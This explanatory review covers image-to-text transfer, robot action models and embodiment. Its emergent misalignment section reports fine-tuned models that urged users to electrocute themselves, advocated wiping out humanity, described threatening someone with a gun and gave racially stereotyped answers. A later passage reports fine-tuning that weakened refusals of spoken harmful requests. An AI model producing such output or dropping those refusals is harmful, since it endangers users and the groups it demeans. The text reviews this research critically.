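In the tasks that improved, image training gave the model practice at a skill it could reuse on text. In the small model's puzzle, the second list and the question were in words even when the first list was a picture, so learning to bind by content changed how the model handled text. Questions about photographs resemble questions about written scenes. Predicting captions for pictures may require keeping track of where things are, which would also help with routes and towers.

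To count shapes from code, the model would have to work out from the coordinates what the drawing looks like, which ordinary image training doesn't teach it to do. When a Qwen2.5-VL model is given a picture, its image encoder supplies the visual representation, so the language model never has to produce one from text. Results improved when Singh and colleagues trained it to do so.

This explanation fits the results, but it was devised after they were known, and one result fits it less well. On a task of naming a shape from its coordinates, Wu and colleagues' largest model ended up somewhat better with images than with blanks. Perhaps models that train on images from the start connect text and vision more closely than models that add them later.

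If the explanation is right, training on pictures of car washes would help with the car wash question only if it made the model keep track of where the car is. Wu and colleagues found that images gave no lasting advantage for everyday physical knowledge, which suggests that training on ordinary pictures and captions doesn't reliably do this.

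## How harmful behaviour trained with images spreads to text

Training on images can help a model answer some text-only questions, such as how to follow a route or stack blocks. Harmful behaviour learned from images might also spread to text. This is easier to test than most kinds of failure generalisation, because researchers train the failure into the model themselves and know which examples caused it.

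### Insecure code and its side effects

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of an assistant writing code with security holes. The resulting model also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick cash, and advocated wiping out humanity. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment, meaning broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples.

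Training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational, didn't produce the effect, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025). So learning to write insecure code isn't enough to cause it. How often the effect appears depends heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the rate was 20 per cent on eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected afterwards for interesting behaviour, but 6 per cent on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

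Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models, comparing each model trained on insecure code with a copy trained on secure code. When the two copies of DeepSeek-V3.1 had to finish a sentence about what they would do if someone betrayed them, the secure-code copy wrote "end the friendship", while the insecure-code copy described threatening the person with a gun. GPT-4o showed the effect again, but only two of the 12 open-weight models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, showed it in both training runs.

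### A model trained on faces

In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) looked for the same effect in the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, which accepts images. They collected about 1,800 photographs of faces, each with a question about the person and an answer based on racial stereotypes, and fine-tuned the model on 1,500 of them. They then gave it 150 text-only questions on unrelated subjects and 250 questions about unrelated photographs.

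Another vision-language model scored the answers from 0 (no misalignment) to 100 (severe misalignment). Gemma answered each question three times, and Gulati and Raval kept the worst score for each question, then averaged those scores over all the questions.

They also varied how much the fine-tuning could change the model. Their method, low-rank adaptation, leaves each of the model's weight matrices W fixed and trains a small correction to it, called an adapter:

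W′ = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, B is a d × r matrix and A is an r × k matrix, where r is the adapter's rank. Training then adjusts r(d + k) numbers instead of dk. For a matrix with 2,560 rows and 2,560 columns, that is about 41,000 numbers at rank 8 and 655,000 at rank 128, compared with 6.6 million in the full matrix.

| Adapter rank | Unrelated questions with images | Unrelated questions in text |
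|---|---|---|
| 8 | 39.1 | 1.2 |
| 128 | 70.7 | 41.2 |

Before fine-tuning, the model scored about 1.4 on the questions with images. At rank 8, the harm had therefore spread to unrelated photographs but hardly at all to text, so a developer who tested the model only with text would have missed it. The rank-8 image score is a little doubtful, because Gulati and Raval give the same figure for a different run, in which only a tenth of the training data was harmful. Scores were higher with images than with text at every rank they tried.

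The strong effect in Gemma, a small model, is not evidence that images were responsible. Insecure code had a consistent effect only on very large models, but a security hole is easy to overlook, whereas the insults in the face data are openly harmful. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) note in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that text datasets of bad medical, financial and sports advice also cause more emergent misalignment than insecure code does.

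### What the scores include

Keeping the worst of three answers makes the model look more harmful than it usually is. If each answer has probability p of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer in three is 1 − (1 − p)³, which is 0.78 when p is 0.4. Averaging all three answers instead lowered the image score at rank 128 from 70.7 to 55.2. The image scores were still higher than the text scores at every rank, so keeping the worst answer didn't create the gap.

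A bigger problem is that the judge's instructions count misdescribing an image as a sign of misalignment. One answer that described a skydiving scene unrelated to the photograph scored 95. A model can't make that mistake on a text-only question, so part of the gap may come from damage to Gemma's ability to describe images.

Domingues and colleagues' definition of emergent misalignment would exclude such damage. Fine-tuning must cause the behaviour, both the question and the harmful content must fall outside the training subject, and a loss of ability doesn't count. They score eight kinds of behaviour separately, including discrimination, dangerous content and hallucination (stating things that are false or made up). In tests of eight models and 13 datasets, they found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could misbehave in quite different ways.

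An image score of 70.7 could likewise include several different kinds of failure. Everyday photographs often include people, and a racial stereotype about someone in a photograph is close to what Gemma was trained to produce. Dangerous advice about a picture of a kitchen would be much better evidence that the harmful behaviour had spread broadly. Gulati and Raval don't report separate scores for these two kinds of failure.

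Gulati and Raval also lack a control that Domingues and colleagues used for 12 of their 13 datasets: a model trained on the same questions with good answers. Gulati and Raval wrote a safe answer to each question about a face, but they report no model trained only on those answers. Such a model would show how much of the change came simply from fine-tuning on faces. Domingues and colleagues' controls showed almost no emergent misalignment.

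### Nearness to the training data

Gulati and Raval conclude that text-only tests may greatly underestimate the harm in a vision-language model. Their results support this, at least for a model that learned the harm from images. But the training questions all came with photographs, so the image test was closer to the training data than the text test was. The results therefore don't show that perception makes harm spread further.

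Li and colleagues found good evidence that closeness matters in models trained and tested on text. They ran each model before fine-tuning and recorded its internal state for every training prompt and every test prompt. If c is the average state for the training prompts and h(x) is the state for a test prompt x, the distance between them is

d(x) = 1 − cos(h(x), c)

After fine-tuning, prompts at a smaller distance received more harmful answers. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. The −0.73 figure probably overstates how well distance predicts the answer to a single prompt, because Li and colleagues averaged the answers in groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the model layer with the best result. In three of the four datasets, the nearer prompts also tended to be more open-ended,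 which gives a model more opportunity to produce a harmful answer.

The format of the training data matters too. Li and colleagues turned medical questions with bad answers into programming exercises with the same content. Such changes in format cut emergent misalignment by 52.5 per cent on average. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, also reproduced emergent misalignment and found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the dataset. Removing the photograph from a question also changes its format, so we should expect less harm in Gemma's text answers even if seeing faces had no special effect.

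In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked at what else governs the spread, again in text. They found that:

- misalignment usually increased as the model fitted its training data more closely;
- the model's internal states before fine-tuning predicted 20 to 50 per cent of the variation in how harmful its answers to different questions would later be;
- fine-tuning moved the internal states for training and test questions in similar directions, and the movements were more alike where the questions had more in common to begin with.

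The first of these results could explain why Gemma's scores rose with rank, since a larger adapter can fit the face data better. Similarly, Schreiber and Goldstein found that their models had learned an average of 93 per cent of the coding task before any broader harm appeared. Perhaps harmful behaviour spreads first to questions similar to the training data, and to more distant ones only as the fit improves. That would explain why text was almost unaffected at rank 8 but not at rank 128.

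Gulati and Raval put the adapters in both the vision and the language parts of Gemma, which may also have widened the gap. A written question never passes through the vision part, so any changes there could affect only the answers about images.

Gulati and Raval could check how much closeness matters without training another model. They would measure how far each of the 400 test questions is from the face data, then compare image and text questions at similar distances. If the image questions still received more harmful answers, closeness of this kind couldn't be the whole explanation.

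### The missing experiment

Testing whether learning from images makes harm spread further would require a second model trained on the same harmful content in text. Its training data would keep the same questions and answers but replace the photographs of faces with written descriptions. Both models would then take the same test twice, once with photographs and once with written descriptions of them. Gulati and Raval gave their one model two tests that asked about different things, so even its own results aren't a matched comparison.

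The table shows what the model trained on text would score at rank 128 under simple assumptions, if Gulati and Raval's scores held up on matched tests.

| | Tested with images | Tested with text |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on images (measured) | 70.7 | 41.2 |
| Trained on text, if only closeness to the training data matters | 41.2 | 70.7 |
| Trained on text, if images bring out more harm whatever the training | 70.7 | 41.2 |
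| Trained on text, if learning from images also makes harm spread further | Below 70.7 | Below 41.2 |

In practice several of these effects could occur together. If s(I, T) is the score of a model trained on images and tested with text, and the other scores follow the same pattern, the effect of training on images is

[s(I, I) + s(I, T) − s(T, I) − s(T, T)] / 2

The effects of closeness and of the kind of test cancel out in this expression. Under the grounding hypothesis, the result can be positive or negative, but it can't be zero if images change how far harm spreads on average. Gulati and Raval measured only the first two terms.

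The two models would also have to learn the original harmful behaviour equally well. If the model trained on text had learned the stereotypes less thoroughly, it might show less harm elsewhere for that reason alone, given what Zhang and colleagues found about fit. The experimenter could check this by testing the models on faces and descriptions held back from training.

### Training on speech or on transcripts

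An experiment on sound comes close to the missing comparison. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) fine-tuned two models that accept speech as input. The training data were harmless questions and answers, presented as recordings in one version and as transcripts of the same items in another. They then gave the models harmful requests in a synthetic voice and measured how often the models gave harmful answers instead of refusing.

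| Model | Before fine-tuning | After training on transcripts | After training on speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.7% | 2.1% | 20.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.2% | 16.4% | 9.4% |

Training on speech did more damage than training on transcripts in Audio Flamingo 3, but less in Qwen2.5-Omni. The test was in speech, so the training data's closeness to the test doesn't alone explain the results in both models. These results are for one set of harmful requests and for training on the quarter of the data whose wording was closest to harmful requests. The rates also varied erratically with the amount of data. After training on speech, Qwen2.5-Omni's rate was 12.5 per cent with half the data and 2.7 per cent with three quarters of it.

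Roh and colleagues attribute the difference to how each model passes sound to its language model. Audio Flamingo 3 compresses sound into a form that they think is far from the text the model learned to refuse on. Qwen2.5-Omni keeps sound and text closer together, so training on text can weaken its refusals of spoken requests more. Measurements inside the models fit this explanation. In Audio Flamingo 3, a signal associated with refusing collapsed after training on speech but survived training on transcripts. The evidence is weaker for Qwen2.5-Omni, because the researchers needed examples of compliance to identify the signal, and the model had complied with only one of the 520 harmful requests before fine-tuning.

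This experiment measured lost refusals after harmless training, which is different from emergent misalignment because a model that no longer refuses a dangerous request may still answer ordinary questions normally. By contrast, *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that training on threatening pictures protected models against image-based attacks better than safety training in text did, but the two kinds of training also differed in content.

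The speech results suggest that the outcome of the missing experiment could depend on the model. Harmful behaviour might spread between images and text more or less easily in a model that passes images to its language model differently from Gemma 3. An experimenter would therefore need to repeat the comparison on several model designs before attributing any difference to learning from images.

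## Robot models trained on movement

Unlike a model that learns from photographs, a model trained on movement has to act on what it sees. If contact with the world corrects errors, it should fail in more sensible ways. For example, it should reach slightly to the left when a bottle stands slightly to the left of its usual place. In simulated tests in 2025, several well-known robot models reached for the usual place instead.

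### From an instruction to a movement

A vision-language-action model is a vision-language model trained further to output robot movements. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, compares Google's July 2023 announcement of RT-2 to the arrival of GPT-3 in language.

Developers begin with a vision-language model that can recognise objects and answer questions about them. They then collect demonstrations, often by having a person steer the robot by remote control. Each recording contains camera images, the positions of the robot's joints, the movements it made, and a written instruction such as "clean up the kitchen". *Large VLM-based Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenVLA, an open model, learned from about 970,000 real-world demonstrations.

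Training then makes the recorded movements more probable. If o_t is what the cameras and joint sensors register at time t, ℓ is the instruction, and a_t to a_{t+H} are the next recorded movements, training maximises the average of

log p(a_t, …, a_{t+H} | o_t, ℓ)

Robot models trained on movement learn to predict the next movement, much as language models learn to predict the next word. RT-2 and OpenVLA convert movements into tokens and output them as they would a sentence.

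Other models have a smaller second network, called an action expert, that produces smoother movements. π0, from the company Physical Intelligence, uses flow matching, a relative of the diffusion method behind many image generators. Its action expert starts with random numbers and adjusts them over several rounds until they form a plausible sequence of movements. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later model that produces 50 movements in five rounds, enough for one second on most of the company's robots.

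### Small changes to a familiar task

Many developers test these models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a bottle in a basket. The best models succeed more than 95 per cent of the time. But Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test tasks are the same as the training tasks, apart from shifts in the objects' positions too small to notice. A model could therefore do well by repeating the movements it learned.

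*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models, some of them variants of one another, changing one thing at a time. The table shows π0's success rate and the average drop in success rate across all ten models.

| What changed | π0's success rate | Average drop, ten models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.2% | |
| Camera position or angle | 15.8% | 62 points |
| Starting position of the robot arm | 6.6% | 60 points |
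| Noise or blur in the images | 79.4% | 40 points |
| Layout of the objects | 70.4% | 30 points |
| Lighting | 79.6% | 30 points |
| Wording of the instruction | 61.0% | 25 points |
| Background | 78.5% | 23 points |

π0 coped fairly well with a new tabletop or dimmer light. It almost always failed when the arm started in a different position, although the task and the objects were the same. Someone picking up a cup would hardly notice whether her elbow was bent a little more than usual. This is the kind of change that training on movement should have prepared a model for, and it did more damage to π0 than any other.

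The layout score combines two changes: adding objects to the table and moving the target object. Adding objects made little difference to π0, but moving the target did much more harm. Zhou and colleagues found the same when they moved objects by increasing distances. OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded once the object had moved more than 0.2 units in the simulator, while the newer π0.5 still succeeded sometimes up to about 0.4. The arm kept going to where the object had been in training.

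A camera on the robot's wrist helps with some of these changes, because it shows the hand and the object together wherever the main camera is placed. When Fei and colleagues moved the main camera, OpenVLA-OFT, an improved OpenVLA, succeeded 59.7 per cent of the time, compared with 16.8 per cent for a version without a wrist camera. The wrist camera didn't help when the arm started in a new position, where the success rate was 37.2 per cent with it and 43.7 per cent without.

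Fei and colleagues also tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT. If two changes had independent effects, and one left 80 per cent of the successes and the other 50 per cent, together they would leave 40 per cent. The pairs consistently reduced success by more than independent effects would. Tests of single changes would therefore overstate how reliable the model is in a real kitchen, where the light, the layout and the view may all be new at once.

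### Ignoring the instruction

Rewording the instruction did relatively little harm, so Fei and colleagues tested whether the models understood language well by leaving the instruction blank. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one group of tasks and much worse only on the longest ones. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the robot tended to fetch the original object.

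Zhou and colleagues saw similar behaviour when the task was to put salad dressing in a basket. When they replaced the dressing with a can of soup, the robot picked up the soup. When nothing was there, it closed its gripper on empty air. It still fetched the salad dressing when the instruction was "fdsgfdsgsd".

Rewording the instructions lowered π0's score by 33 points and OpenVLA's by 50, so the words had some effect. Fei and colleagues' conclusion that almost all the models ignore instructions is therefore too strong, though on many tasks the scene clearly had more influence than the instruction.

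The training data give the models little reason to listen. As Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *APT*, a demonstration has a great many images and movements but usually only one instruction. Suppose a certain kitchen always comes with the instruction to put the bowl on the stove. Then the instruction adds nothing to what the image v already reveals about the right movement a:

p(a | v, ℓ) = p(a | v)

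A model that ignores the words can predict every movement in that kitchen perfectly. This shortcut resembles the one that image training removed from Buzeta and colleagues' small models, but here the model learned it from data full of perception and action.

The failures generalise predictably. A model that repeats a remembered path should fail whenever the right movement differs from the remembered one, because the bottle has moved, the arm has started elsewhere or the user wants something different. It should succeed when the two movements match, even if the instruction is nonsense. Nobody gave people these tasks for comparison, but it is hard to imagine someone closing her hand on empty air and carrying on as if she held a bottle.

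### More variety, or a different order of training

More varied demonstrations fix some of these failures. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 additional successful runs in changed scenes. Its success rate rose from 55.6 to 92.8 per cent with a moved camera, but only from 21.7 to 30.3 per cent with a new starting position. The camera failures therefore seem to have come mostly from narrow training data, while the starting-position failures either have another cause or would take much more data to fix.

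Xu and colleagues changed the order of training instead. They split the model's choice of movement into two factors:

p(a | v, ℓ) ∝ p(a | v) · p(ℓ | v, a)

The first factor covers the movements that make sense in a scene, and the second covers how well the instruction fits each of them. In a kitchen with a bowl and a cup, the first would be high for reaching for either, and the second would be higher for the cup if the user had asked for it. In their method, APT (action expert pretraining), Xu and colleagues first trained the action expert on images and movements without instructions, then added the instructions and trained the whole model.

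They tested it on two of the changes in LIBERO-PRO. In one, objects swapped places while the instruction stayed the same. In the other, the instruction named a different object in the same scene. These are average success rates over four groups of tasks:

| Model | Objects swapped | New target object |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0% | 0% |
| π0 | 0% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 21% | 1% |
| APT | 27% | 28% |

APT still failed almost three quarters of the time, but it sometimes fetched an object other than the one it had practised with. On a real robot, Xu and colleagues asked for unfamiliar objects and containers in unfamiliar surroundings. APT succeeded in 28 of 40 attempts and π0.5 in 16. The two performed similarly with familiar objects (29 and 27 out of 30).

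The real robot also had to carry out two tasks from one long instruction, such as putting a tea bag in a box, closing the box, and then placing a pepper on a plate. π0.5 could do each task when asked separately, but when given both at once, it usually kept putting things in the box. APT did much better.

π0.5 differs from APT in many ways, but Xu and colleagues also compared versions of their own model with and without the first stage. In a simulated test with unfamiliar objects, the first stage raised success from 56 to 84 per cent. Some of the gain may come from extra training, since the first stage came on top of the second. But it gave the model no new kind of contact with the world, because its images and movements came from the same robot data. How a model learns from its experience can evidently matter as much as whether it has any.

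### Unfamiliar kitchens and homes

The strongest robot models of 2026 depend much less on remembered paths. Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data, and it followed most of its instructions. They also gave it instructions that contradicted its training data, in which rubbish always goes in the bin and dishes go in a tub. When told to do the reverse, π0.7 did so far more reliably than earlier models from the same company. Moving food from the microwave back to the fridge was harder, and π0.7 needed a second model to generate pictures of what each step should achieve.

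π0.7 also folded shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms, although all its laundry demonstrations came from smaller robots. It succeeded 80 per cent of the time. Ten experienced human operators who were new to folding with these arms succeeded 80.6 per cent of the time. π0.7 gripped the cloth from straight above, whereas the demonstrators had tilted the smaller robot's gripper, so it wasn't just replaying their movements. Equal success rates don't show that π0.7 and the operators failed in the same way, however.

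The improvement seems to come partly from variety in the training data. Ai and colleagues trained one version without the fifth of the data that covered the widest range of tasks, and another without a random fifth. The first did much worse on new tasks, although both had the same amount of data. π0.7 often succeeds more than 90 per cent of the time on tasks it has trained on, and 60 to 80 per cent on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot.

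Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a failure that resembles the car wash error. When asked to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, the robot made a few false starts and then did only part of the job. It did much better when a person named each step, such as opening the air fryer. It could perform the separate movements but couldn't work out the whole sequence from the request, just as some language models needed prompting to think of the car.

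The largest recent trial in real homes used humanoid robots from the company Figure. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that Figure's Helix 2.5 model completed 56 per cent of its attempts to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds in 30 unfamiliar homes. A version without pretraining on recordings of human behaviour completed 9 per cent. A Chinese news report, 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, says that the two versions had the same design and task data, and that the robots had practised the three tasks elsewhere, so only the homes and objects were new.

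This is a large effect from recorded human experience. But the version without pretraining had learned from far less data overall, so some of the gain may come from the amount of data. Helix 2.5 also didn't start from a vision-language model, so we can't infer from this result what training on movement adds to one. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 followed in November. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) calls it the company's most capable vision-language-action model.

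### What happens to the language model

Training on movement could damage what a vision-language model has already learned. A new action expert starts with random parameters, so its early errors are large and carry little useful information. If training adjusts the whole model to reduce those errors, it may disturb the language model's existing representations. Some developers prevent this with knowledge insulation, which stops the action expert's errors from changing the language model.

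In Xu and colleagues' simulated test, insulation alone made little difference with unfamiliar objects (58 per cent, compared with 56 without it). With the first stage of training included, the insulated version reached 74 per cent and the version that let the language model change reached 84. So, as far as the robot's behaviour shows, training on movement doesn't have to harm the language model.

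Robots use knowledge from outside their own data. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) compares the full model with a version trained without captions, questions about images and other web material.

| Success rate | With web data | Without web data |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning tasks | 83% | 82% |
| Moving unfamiliar kinds of object | 94% | 74% |

The web data helped only when the robot had to find something its demonstrations didn't cover. It may have preserved what the original vision-language model knew, or taught the model about those objects during robot training. Either way, training on language and pictures helped with movement. To support the hypothesis about grounding, practice at moving things would have to improve answers to written questions.

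These experiments don't test that, because they measure what robots do. Knowledge insulation even makes it less likely, since the language model can't learn from the action expert's mistakes. (π0.7's language model does still learn to predict movements in the form of tokens.)

A direct test would train two copies of one vision-language model on the same robot videos and instructions. One copy would get the real movements, and the other would get movements from unrelated recordings. Both would then answer written questions about carrying sofas and heating soup. If practice at movement improves physical reasoning in text, the copy trained on the real movements should make fewer errors, with the largest improvement on questions whose answers depend on how things move.

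### Copying movements and living with the results

Even π0 is grounded by the definition used here, because its internal states connect to cameras, joints and movements. But the movements it produced during training had no physical effect. The training procedure compares the model's movement with the demonstrator's and does not measure whether the bottle ends up in the basket, so π0 could learn only how its movements differed from a person's.

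This may explain why the robots in Zhou and colleagues' tests grasped at nothing. Demonstrators rarely reach for an object that isn't there, so the recordings would contain few examples of someone noticing the mistake and stopping. Fingertip touch sensors, like those on the robot in Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, might help by registering an empty grip, but a model that only copies successful demonstrations may never learn how to respond to it.

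π0.7 learns partly from results. Its training data include failed attempts and recordings of earlier models, some of which had improved by reinforcement learning on real tasks. People marked the mistakes and scored each attempt from 1 to 5. In use, the developers ask π0.7 for a score of 5 and no mistakes. Without the recordings of earlier models' attempts, it did worse on making espresso, folding laundry and building boxes, mainly because it was slower.

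Ai and colleagues trained eight models to fold laundry, using either the best 30, 50 or 80 per cent of the human demonstrations or all of them, with and without quality labels. The models with labels kept improving as worse demonstrations were added, whereas adding them could make the models without labels worse. π0.7 learned from the results of other robots' actions, partly through human judgements of them, much as a text-only model learns about sofas from people who have carried them.

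RIPT-VLA offers a more direct comparison because it trains further by trial and error, with a reward for success. Fei and colleagues tested it under the same changes as OpenVLA-OFT, which learned by imitation.

| What changed | OpenVLA-OFT (imitation) | RIPT-VLA (trial and error) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.1% | 97.5% |
| Camera | 59.7% | 58.3% |
| Starting position | 37.2% | 36.7% |
| Wording | 81.5% | 80.1% |
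| Layout | 77.1% | 76.5% |

The scores are almost identical, so in this case learning from the results of its actions did not change the model's pattern of failure. This is evidence against the idea that interaction corrects errors by itself, but it is a weak test of what interaction could do. On the standard tasks, a memorised path works nearly every time, so trial and error would keep rewarding it. If the bottle were in a different place each time the model practised, the model would fail until it learned to find the bottle by sight.

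## Hunger, fatigue and other bodily states

A robot that closes its gripper on empty air is no worse off, but a person who keeps missing her food goes hungry. Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models*, think AI research has neglected this difference. They call interaction with the world external embodiment, and robot models have some of it. Internal embodiment is a lasting record of the system's own condition and some way to keep that condition within limits. In people, this includes temperature, blood sugar and water balance, and biologists call their regulation homeostasis.

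Kadambi and colleagues argue that internal states also restrain behaviour. In UCLA Health's *AI can describe human experiences but lacks experience in an actual 'body'*, Kadambi compares the body to a "built-in safety system" because it registers when someone is uncertain or depleted. McNulty (2026), in *Why AI needs a "body" to truly understand the world*, reports that the team expects a model with such states to hold back an answer or look for more information more often, where current models guess confidently. These states could track uncertainty or processing load, and wouldn't have to copy biology.

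This is still a proposal, and Kadambi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet given a multimodal language model internal embodiment in the biological sense. They cite an experiment in which simpler agents helped one another only when their internal states were coupled. But if one agent's condition worsens whenever its partner's does, helping the partner also relieves the helper, so the result doesn't show that needs alone make a system considerate. For language models, they suggest a test in which energy or temperature drifts and the model has to rest or find food, even when this interrupts its task.

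### Recognising people from moving dots

Kadambi and colleagues' main evidence about current models comes from point-light displays, in which about a dozen dots mark the joints of a human body. People readily see a person in them, but Gemini 2.0 called one a constellation. Later Gemini models did better with an upright figure, but even Gemini 2.5 Pro failed when the figure was rotated by 20 degrees.

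In *Evaluating point-light biological motion in multimodal large language models*, Kadambi, Iacoboni and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test with 158 recordings of one person performing actions such as walking, dancing and sweeping. Each model saw eight frames and chose among three labels for the action.

| | Correct label |
|---|---|
| People | 93.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 41.1% |
| GPT-5 | 40.5% |
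| GPT-4o | 37.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.1% |
| Guessing | 33.3% |

With 158 recordings, luck could easily move a score by four points, so most of these models may have been guessing. Models also struggle to produce the displays. In *Can Large Models Fool the Eye?*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2025) found that over 90 per cent of 53 models couldn't generate even a basic human figure out of dots.

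The gap is large, but only two people took the test, and the result is weak evidence about bodies. The eight frames were consecutive and would last about a quarter of a second at 30 frames a second, so the comparison is fair only if the two people saw no more than that. Gemini also improved at recognising the upright figure without acquiring a body. UCLA Health attributes human success to a lifetime of bodily experience, but notes that even newborns, who have moved in the womb but never walked, can recognise these displays. Even if experience of walking did explain the gap, we would learn nothing from it about hunger or fatigue.

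### A network that depends on its own answers

The nearest thing to a test of internal embodiment is older and much smaller. Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, built a network that classifies images of handwritten digits and whose ability to learn depends on its answers. The link is the learning rate, which controls how much each example changes the network's parameters. Digits from 5 to 9 can raise it and digits from 0 to 4 can lower it. If η is the current rate, δ a small step and ŷ the network's guess, the rate on offer is

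η′ = η + δ if ŷ ≥ 5

η′ = η − δ if ŷ ≤ 4

The rate starts at 0.005 and δ is a tenth of that. Every 100 images or so, the program does the following:

1. The network guesses the digit, which fixes η′.
2. One simulated copy of the network trains on the last 100 images at the rate η′, and another trains on them at the rate η.
3. If the first copy then classifies those images more accurately, the network adopts η′. Otherwise it keeps η.

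Man and colleagues then picked two digits at random and swapped their labels, so that, for example, every picture of a zero counted as a nine. They compared their network with one whose learning rate stayed constant and one whose rate varied at random, running each 20 times.

With no swaps, the network with the constant rate was the most accurate. The self-regulating network was only slightly less accurate up to about 10 swaps per pass through the data. At 500 swaps per pass, or one every 100 images, the constant-rate network fell almost to chance (about 10 per cent for ten digits), while the self-regulating network kept improving. The results were similar for pictures of clothing.

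Man and colleagues attribute the benefit to vulnerability, since a network that misreads a digit may also misjudge what the digit will do to it. Their published pseudocode doesn't support this explanation. If the network mistakes a 3 for an 8, the program tests a higher learning rate and applies it if it helps. The true digit never affects the learning rate, so the mistake does no harm of the kind they describe. The method then amounts to trying out learning rates on recent data. A control that chose at random whether to raise or lower the rate, then ran the same test, would show whether the digits contribute anything. A constant but higher rate might also have coped better with frequent swaps, and Man and colleagues say they didn't compare their method with standard ones for adjusting the rate.

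The regulation was also less like a body's than the name suggests, because the network quickly raised its learning rate when swaps became frequent but hardly lowered it again when they became rare.

No replication or larger version seems to have followed. More recent work on artificial needs mostly concerns other kinds of system. Grimbly et al. (2026), in *Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent*, compare simulated agents that must find food and water before their reserves reach zero and that differ only in how they divide attention among their needs. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) proposes variables such as energy and heat, with a penalty that success at a task can't offset. Neither paper tests whether needs would change a language model's errors.

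### Tired people and long conversations

If bodily states shape human errors, they should affect how failures spread. A tired person should get worse at many tasks at once and recover after sleep. Suppose a woman makes a serious mistake at each of two unrelated tasks on 5 per cent of rested days and 25 per cent of tired days, and half her days are tired ones. Her average is 15 per cent for each task. But if she has made a mistake at one today, the chance that she also makes one at the other is

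(0.05² + 0.25²) / (0.05 + 0.25) = 0.22

For a model with the same averages and no shared state, it would still be 0.15.

Sleep research supports the prediction, although tiredness affects some tasks far more than others. Lo, Groeger and colleagues (2012), in *Effects of Partial and Acute Total Sleep Deprivation on Performance*, kept 36 people awake for about 40 hours after a week of either short or long nights. Performance got worse on every measure. In an attention task, which involved responding quickly to an occasional signal, the speed of people's slowest responses fell to 46 to 49 per cent of the previous day's level. In a harder memory task, which involved comparing each item with the one three places earlier, accuracy fell only to 91 or 92 per cent of its previous level. Speed and accuracy are on different scales, but standardised effect sizes also showed more harm to attention than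 to memory.

García, Del Angel and colleagues (2021) found in *Sleep deprivation effects on basic cognitive processes* that after 24 hours awake, students had declined significantly on four of the eight abilities measured, including sustained attention and the ability to suppress a habitual response. Boredom with repeated tests can't explain these results, because the study included a control group who slept normally. According to *Effects of total sleep deprivation on performance*, a night without sleep raised people's average number of attention lapses from 1.76 to 9.40 and also made them less accurate at a practical task, docking a simulated spacecraft.

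*Neurophysiology of Sleep-Deprivation Part 1*, a review, finds that many behavioural measures disrupted by sleep loss return to normal or nearly so after one full night's sleep. However, *Observing changes in human functioning during induced sleep deficiency and recovery periods* found that after a longer period of short nights, seven days of recovery restored reaction times but only part of the lost accuracy.

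Hunger is a weaker example. *The impact of continuous calorie restriction and fasting on cognition in adults* reviewed 33 studies and found inconsistent effects, though fasting did not appear to harm working memory. *Food for thought* reports that when short fasts do impair thinking, the effect is usually small.

A language model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it, and each new conversation starts from the same point. An error in one conversation therefore shouldn't make errors on other subjects more likely in the next. The model's failures should cluster around certain kinds of input, whereas a tired person's failures also cluster in the periods when they are tired.

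Within one long conversation, however, models do show what seems to be fatigue. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine mostly older models on artificial tasks with up to 32 steps, such as keeping track of account balances. In long tasks, accuracy per step fell from 58 per cent in the first third to 44 per cent in the last. In another task, the model had to follow a hidden chain by inspecting one link at a time. DeepSeek-V3 always succeeded when the chain had four links, but only 27 per cent of the time when it had 16.

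This can be explained without fatigue. A model with a constant 0.9 probability of getting each step right would complete 16 steps without a mistake only 0.9¹⁶ = 19 per cent of the time. The fall in accuracy per step could come from earlier mistakes, because a wrong balance makes later balances wrong too. Mittal found that models rarely recovered after a first error.

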